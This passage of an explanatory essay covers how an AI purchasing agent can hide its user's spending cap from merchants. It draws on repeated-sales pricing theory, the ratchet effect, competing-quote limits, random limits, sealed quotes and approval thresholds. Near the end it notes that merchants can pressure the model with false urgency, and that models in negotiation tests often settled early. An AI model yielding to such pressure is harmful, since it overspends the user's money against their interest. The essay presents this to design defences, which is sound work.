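An agent must withhold every reason for a refusal, including harmless ones. If it says "delivery is too slow" when that is the problem but only "no" when the price is too high, the merchant can infer that a bare "no" means "over budget". The same applies when a merchant asks directly whether the price was the problem. If the agent says it wasn't whenever that is true, and otherwise declines to comment, then declining reveals that the price was too high.

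The timing of a refusal can reveal its reason even when the agent doesn't state it. Suppose checking the cap takes a few milliseconds and comparing other shops takes five seconds. If the agent checks the cap first and stops when an offer fails, it refuses offers above the cap almost immediately. The merchant can then treat fast refusals as evidence that the price was above the cap and ignore the slow ones. To prevent this, the agent can run every check on every offer and always reply after the same delay, such as ten seconds.

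A long delay can be just as revealing. If the agent asks its user to approve offers above the cap, a refusal that arrives after 20 minutes probably means the offer was above the cap. The agent could instead refuse immediately, consult the user separately, and request a new quote if the user agrees to pay more.

The agent's next actions also provide evidence. If it refuses the grinder at $190 and buys it a minute after the price falls to $180, the price was almost certainly the reason. If it refuses and then looks only at cheaper grinders in the same shop, that is a weaker hint. The agent could avoid giving this hint by browsing before it asks for a quote, when the merchant has no refusal to explain.

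The merchant can also use documents to rule out explanations for a refusal. If it received AP2's open Checkout Mandate during an earlier attempt and the grinder is among the permitted items, the merchant knows that the agent isn't refusing because it wants a different model. A card decline that cites an amount limit removes the remaining doubt about the reason, whatever the agent has said.

### What unexplained refusals cost

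An honest merchant often needs to know why an agent refused an offer in order to make a sale. Suppose a user has a $130 cap and a grinder costs $140, but the shop has a 10% discount for new customers that would lower the price to $126. If the agent says "over budget", the shop can offer the discount. If it says only "no", the shop may not bother, because a discount won't help if the problem is the delivery date. The shop would then lose a sale that both sides would have accepted at $126.

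A shop that has to guess why the agent refused may guess wrong. If the cart contained the wrong colour and the shop lowers the price instead, it wastes one of the agent's limited attempts. A shop that tries several corrections may also look as if it is probing for the cap.

Card issuers already classify most declines as generic and discuss the details only with the cardholder, according to Stripe's *Card declines*. This limits what a shop can do to save the sale. When it knows the reason, it can ask the customer to correct a mistyped card number, or offer payment in instalments to someone with insufficient funds. After a generic decline, Stripe advises the shop to have the customer contact the issuer.

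A purchasing agent could refuse the merchant's offer without giving a reason, then explain the refusal in full to the user. The user can then raise the cap or accept a later delivery. This works less well when the user is away, since the item may have sold out by the time they read the message.

The agent can also state everything except its price limit before it asks for a quote, such as the exact model, the colour and the latest delivery date. An honest merchant can then assemble a suitable cart at the first attempt. But a refusal then has fewer possible explanations other than price. If stating these requirements reduces q from 0.2 to 0.05, the long-run number of offers needed to find the cap falls from about 11 to eight. That seems a reasonable trade-off for completing more purchases, particularly if the agent also limits the number of offers it considers.

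A company that runs many agents could send each merchant a monthly summary of why agents refused its offers, for example 60% over delivery and 25% over price. The merchant could then improve its delivery without learning why any particular agent refused. The summary should combine refusals from many customers and leave out the prices they refused, or the merchant could use it to estimate how caps vary among its customers.

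## Refusing offers the agent could afford

Besides refusing at random, an agent can deliberately refuse offers it could afford, so that the merchant underestimates its spending cap and quotes a lower price next time. This helps only if the agent buys from that merchant again, as with the café's monthly coffee order.

Economists call this problem the ratchet effect. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) studies it in planned economies. A factory that produces a lot this year gets a higher target next year, so its managers hold back. The effect arises because the planner can't commit to how it will revise the targets. A buyer has the same reason to refuse offers it could afford when a merchant raises its price after every acceptance.

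### Two orders of coffee

Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, compare buyers who accept any affordable price with buyers who think ahead. The first kind behave like satisficing agents. Suppose the café will place two orders, the merchant considers every cap from $0 to $200 equally likely, and the coffee costs it nothing to supply. The cap also measures what a case is worth to the café. On this scale, the results are:

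| Buyers | First price | Second price after an acceptance | Second price after a refusal | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All satisficing | $114 | $114 | $57 | $114 |
| All thinking ahead | $60 | $120 | $60 | $90 |
| Either kind, with a fixed price | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Buyers who think ahead know that accepting $60 raises the next price to $120, so those with caps below $120 refuse the first offer. The merchant then earns less than it would from a fixed price. A café with a $183 cap pays about $229 for two cases in the first row and $180 in the second.

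An agent can also gain by thinking ahead when all the others satisfice. With a $160 cap, it gains $92 by buying both cases at $114 each. If it refuses the first and buys the second at $57, it gains $103, although the café goes a month without coffee. Above a cap of about $171, the agent does better by buying both, because refusing would lose it more on the first case than it would save on the second.

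When there are more orders, the buyer gives up a smaller share of the total by refusing one, and each refusal can lower more prices. Devanur, Peres and Sivan (2014), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales*, describe earlier proofs that a merchant unable to commit to future prices charges the lowest possible price on all but the last few orders. Patel and colleagues show that this prediction doesn't hold in an endless series of orders if some buyers satisfice. In the outcomes they consider most natural, the merchant learns about caps and earns a guaranteed share of what it could earn by committing to prices in advance.

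A merchant can reduce the buyer's incentive to refuse by promising never to raise its price after a purchase. Suppose there are 100 orders and caps are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. Devanur and colleagues calculate that a merchant with this promise earns about seven times the maximum cap in total. Without the promise, its total revenue stays below a fixed amount no matter how many orders there are. Committing to the best fixed price would earn it 25 times the maximum cap.

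If the buyer is patient and thinks ahead, no pricing rule that adapts to the buyer's replies earns more than the best fixed price, even for a merchant that can commit to any rule. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) call this the No Learning Theorem in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) concludes that such a merchant may do better to post all its prices in advance.

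### How much a patient buyer can cost the merchant

The merchants in these models know how caps are distributed. Amin and colleagues proved a limit that also holds for merchants who don't. It depends on the buyer's patience, measured by a discount factor γ. A buyer with γ = 0.9 values a gain next month at 90% of the same gain today. Adding up these weights over all T orders gives the buyer's discounted horizon:

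T_γ = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T − 1)

For 12 monthly orders, the horizon is 12 if γ = 1 and about 7.2 if γ = 0.9.

For any pricing method the merchant uses, there is some cap for which its regret is at least T_γ/12 times the highest possible cap. If the highest possible cap is $200 and the buyer doesn't discount the future, the merchant can lose at least $200 over 12 orders and $2,000 over 120, so the loss grows in proportion to the number of orders. With γ = 0.9, the horizon T_γ never exceeds 10, so this lower bound on the loss never exceeds $167.

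The proof turns the series of orders into a single sale:

1. For each possible cap, work out the agent's best replies to the merchant's method. Then pick one order at random, giving each order a chance proportional to its discount weight, and treat its price and reply as the outcome of a one-off sale.
2. In this one-off sale, an agent can't gain by imitating an agent with a different cap. If it could, it would also have gained by copying that agent's replies throughout the series, but it was already giving its best replies.
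3. Compare agents with caps of $50 and $100. Suppose the merchant earns R dollars on average from the first. That agent won't pay more than $50 per case on average, so it must receive a case with probability at least R/50.
4. The $100 agent could imitate it. Each case is worth $50 more to the $100 agent, so imitation would gain it at least 50 × R/50 = R. The merchant must leave it at least that much, and so earns at least R less than $100 from it.
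5. The merchant also earns 50 − R less than $50 from the first agent. R and 50 − R can't both be below $25, so the merchant loses at least $25 on one of the two agents.
6. Multiplying this loss by T_γ gives a lower bound for the whole series. Amin and colleagues show that counting later orders at full value can only increase the merchant's regret.

The $25 is an eighth of the $200 maximum. The paper divides the cases less tightly, which is why it states a twelfth.

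The theorem guarantees a loss for at least one cap, but not for every café. It also has little bearing on a merchant that already knows the cap is at least $100, because the proof relies on agents that could have much lower caps.

How long an agent can keep refusing offers depends on how soon its user needs the goods. A café can wait if it has a month's stock or a second supplier, but not if it is out of beans. The chance that the orders will stop makes future gains worth less to both sides. The merchant gains an advantage only if it can wait longer than the buyer. Amin and colleagues find it plausible that sellers can do this in advertising, where space for promoting a film is almost worthless long after the film's release.

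### Pricing against an impatient buyer

A single deliberate refusal can make a binary search underestimate the cap, because the merchant never again quotes above the refused price. In *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Mohri and Muñoz Medina discourage such refusals. Their merchant uses the cautious search that raises prices in small steps, but after a refusal repeats the same price for r orders before lowering it. An agent that wants the lower price has to go without the goods until then.

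Suppose the merchant quotes $164 to the café's agent, whose cap is $183. If the agent accepts, the price stays at $164. If it refuses r times, the price falls permanently to $132. Accepting gains $19 per order from now on, and refusing gains $51 per order after r orders without coffee. Over a long series, refusing pays only if:

γ^r × 51 > 19

With γ = 0.9, this holds for up to nine refusals, so the merchant has to offer the same price ten times. With γ = 0.5, offering it twice is enough. If the agent doesn't discount at all, it will refuse ten times whenever there are at least 16 orders in total. In the real method, the merchant keeps raising the price after acceptances, which gives the agent more reason to refuse.

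The merchant's regret grows in proportion to T_γ × log T × log log T, so it can be small relative to T if the buyer is impatient. But the merchant needs an upper limit for γ to choose r well. If the merchant underestimates the buyer's patience, the deliberate refusals continue, and if it overestimates that patience, it loses many orders instead of one with every genuine refusal.

*On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) improves an algorithm that lowers its price after the penalty period but later returns to the refused price and may go higher. A deliberate refusal therefore doesn't permanently rule out high prices. For a fixed discount factor, the regret grows only like log log T, where T is the number of orders, and the merchant doesn't need to know T in advance. Drutsa also designed a version that never lowers its price.

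A merchant can do better still by offering a choice of quantities. With two options in each round, the method in *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* keeps regret proportional to T_γ, the best rate any method can achieve, no matter how many orders there are.

The same paper shows how much one choice can reveal if the buyer doesn't think ahead. Using the café's numbers, suppose the merchant sells any fraction a of a case for 100a² dollars. If the agent treats its $183 cap as the value of a full case, its gain is 183a − 100a² dollars, which is highest at a = 0.915. The merchant can multiply 0.915 by $200 to get the cap, so it learns from one order what a binary search would need seven offers to find. An agent should therefore choose quantities based on the user's needs, not the cap.

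### What a satisficing agent gives up

A satisficing agent doesn't refuse offers it can afford, so the merchant can search for its cap without repeating refused offers. The merchant's regret then grows only like log log T, even if the user is perfectly patient. Patience protects the user only if the agent is allowed to refuse affordable offers in order to get lower prices later.

A user making a one-off purchase, such as the grinder, has no later orders to make up for the loss from refusing an offer. The company that runs the agent has later orders because it sends many other customers to the same shop. *Learning in repeated auctions* describes a similar situation in advertising, where a few firms bid on behalf of many advertisers and meet the same seller billions of times a day. A company with that many purchases could have its agents refuse personalised price increases, and shops would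 learn that they don't work.

The user whose agent refuses may lose the grinder, while later users get the lower prices. A company shouldn't impose that loss without permission. The loss is small, however, when another shop sells the same grinder at a similar price.

### A limit tied to competing quotes

An agent can set its working limit from the market instead of the cap. Let c be the cap, q the lowest competing quote including delivery and tax, and s the cost of switching to that shop, such as slower delivery or a worse returns policy. The agent accepts a price p only if:

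p ≤ min(c, q + s)

Suppose a rival sells the grinder for $142 and the user loses nothing by switching. The merchant runs its usual binary search. The agent refuses $164, accepts $132, refuses $148, accepts $140, refuses $144, accepts $142 and refuses $143. The merchant has found a limit of $142, which is the rival's price. It would have received the same replies if the cap were $183 or $1,000.

If the merchant then charges $142, the user pays $2 above the ordinary price instead of $43. With a switching cost of $8, the limit rises to $150 and the user can overpay by $10. The agent should therefore estimate this cost carefully, because setting it too high lets the merchant charge more.

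If the cap is below the rival's price, refusals still reveal the cap. This does less harm because a merchant that learns of a $130 cap can use it only to offer the grinder below its ordinary price.

The rule gives little protection in several situations:

- **Unique goods.** There may be no competing quote for a particular concert seat or an antique, so the limit goes back to the cap. A recent price for something similar can help, but the agent can't buy at that price.
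- **Colluding sellers.** If every other shop quotes $190, the limit is again the $183 cap. Since the agent uses the lowest quote, one independent shop at $142 is enough to prevent this.
- **Costly search.** If another quote costs $10 in fees or delay, a merchant can charge up to $10 more before comparing prices becomes worthwhile. When all the shops expect agents not to look further, they can all raise their prices.

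The agent should also compare an offer only with competing quotes at which it could buy immediately. Otherwise, a shop could advertise the grinder for $90 and never deliver it, and the agent would refuse honest offers in the meantime. Conventional software should make the comparison, since models in tests strongly favoured whichever proposal arrived first.

### A random working limit

When there is no useful competing quote, the agent can choose its limit at random. For the grinder, it might draw an amount between $150 and $183, with every value equally likely, and keep it for the whole task. A merchant that searches for the cap then finds the drawn limit instead. The average draw is $166.50, so the agent pays an average of $26.50 above $140, down from $43.

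The drawback is that the agent refuses some reasonable offers. If delivery and tax bring a fair total to $160, the agent refuses whenever the limit it draws is below $160, which happens about 30% of the time.

Against a merchant with unlimited non-binding offers, a fixed limit of $166.50 would do just as well. The user would overpay by the same average amount, and the agent would always accept the fair $160 offer. Randomness helps when the merchant can make only one offer. Suppose the grinder costs the merchant $100 to supply. If it knows that the limit is fixed at $166, it quotes $166. If it knows only that the limit is somewhere between $150 and $183, its expected profit is:

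(p − 100) × (183 − p)/33

Within that range, profit is highest at $150, the one price the agent is certain to accept. A merchant that understands the rule therefore charges only $10 above the ordinary price.

The protection weakens if the agent draws a new limit for every offer, because the merchant can keep trying until it meets a high one. The expected highest of n draws is:

150 + 33 × n/(n + 1)

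Five draws bring this to $177.50. A merchant that quotes $175 once has about a 24% chance of success, but repeating the quote up to five times, with a new draw each time, raises the chance to 75%.

Repeat purchases cause the same problem more slowly. If the café's agent drew a new limit from this range every month, the highest of 12 draws would average about $180. The agent should draw one limit for the whole series of orders, and the software should store it so that restarting a session doesn't produce a new one.

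### Leaving for good, or asking for one final quote

An agent could leave a shop permanently after its first refusal. *Protecting Consumers Against Personalized Pricing* (2020) describes a shopper who faces a personalised price and can buy, leave for good or keep browsing. The seller learns more about the shopper the longer they browse. Leaving prevents the seller from learning more, but the agent also gives up any better offer from the shop.

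Suppose a merchant considers every cap from $100 to $228 equally likely and again pays $100 for the grinder. If a refusal ends the deal, the merchant earns the most on average by quoting $164. This is true even if acceptances aren't binding, because once the agent accepts $164, the extra profit from a higher quote isn't worth the risk of losing the sale. The user with the $183 cap pays $164, which is $19 less than after a full search. But if a user has a $150 cap, the agent refuses the quote and the deal ends, even though both sides would have gained from a sale at $140.

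Asking shops for sealed final quotes adds competition. The agent tells each shop what the user wants, asks for one total price by a deadline, and doesn't show any shop the others' quotes. It then buys from the cheapest shop if that price is within the cap. The winner learns only that the cap is at least its price. The losing shops can't tell whether their quotes were above the cap or another shop was cheaper.

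Suppose two shops take part, and the lowest price each could accept is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $140. A shop makes no profit if it quotes its lowest price, but the more it adds, the more likely it is to lose the sale. If both shops know these odds, the best quote is halfway between the shop's own lowest price and $140, so a shop that could accept $110 quotes $125. The average winning price is about $127 with two shops and $120 with three. The cap doesn't affect these quotes as long as it is above $140.

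The method works only if each shop believes it has a rival. If a list of permitted merchants shows a shop that it is the only one, the shop can quote $164 as before. Shops can also defeat the method by agreeing on their quotes beforehand.

### Asking the user above a lower threshold

The user could let the agent pay up to $155 on its own and require approval for anything between $155 and $183. A merchant that finds the lower threshold can still charge $155 without the user noticing, but that is $15 above the ordinary price, instead of the $43 it could add if the agent could spend $183 without approval.

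The best way to do this is to put only the $155 in the payment mandate. The $183 is either kept in the user's instructions to the agent or not written down at all. A merchant that can read the mandate then learns only the lower number. When the user approves a higher price, the approval applies to that particular cart and doesn't set a new general limit.

The approval request should include the price of the same grinder elsewhere. A user will probably question "$175, usually $140" but may simply approve "$175, within your $183 limit."

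The threshold determines how often the agent interrupts the user. If fair totals are spread evenly from $135 to $165, the agent must ask for approval on a third of purchases with a threshold of $155, and on a sixth with a threshold of $160. For urgent purchases, such as tickets that could sell out, the user may reasonably choose a higher threshold and accept a greater risk of overpaying.

### Which rules an agent can keep

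A refusal protects the user only if the agent doesn't give in when the merchant makes another offer. Some rules are easy to keep because breaking them would leave the user worse off, but others require the agent to turn down an offer the user would be glad to have.

| Rule | When breaking it would help the user | What can keep the agent to it |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse now for lower prices later | The café needs coffee this month | The savings on later orders, if enough remain |
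| Accept only up to the best competing quote plus the switching cost | Rarely, because the other shop is the better choice | The user's own interest |
| Keep one random limit | The draw is $152 and a fair offer is $160 | Software that stores the draw and blocks new ones |
| Leave after one refusal | The shop returns with an offer of $140 | Software that blocks the shop for the rest of the task |
| Accept one sealed quote per shop | A losing shop offers a lower price after the deadline | Software that discards late quotes |
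| Ask above a threshold | The user is away and the item is about to sell out | A payment mandate limited to the threshold |

Instructing the language model isn't enough to enforce the rules that rely on software. A merchant can pressure the model by saying that the offer ends in five minutes or that the refusal must have been a mistake, and models in negotiation tests often settled early. The software should apply these rules after the model has chosen an offer and before the model can sign a mandate.

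The rule also works only if merchants expect the agent to follow it. If they think late quotes still count, they will hold back their best price until after the deadline. One user's agent can't prove in a single purchase that it discards late quotes, but a company whose agents always discard them can build a reputation for doing so.

This kind of reputation is easy to lose. Devanur and colleagues describe a similar problem for a merchant who lowers its price only slowly, because one faster cut would lead buyers to wait for more. Likewise, if a company's agents sometimes return after leaving, shops have a reason to keep their prices high and wait.

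The approval threshold doesn't depend on reputation, because the credential provider will reject a payment above $155 whatever the merchant believes. The agent could show its mandate to prove it can't pay more, but the merchant would then know it can charge $155.
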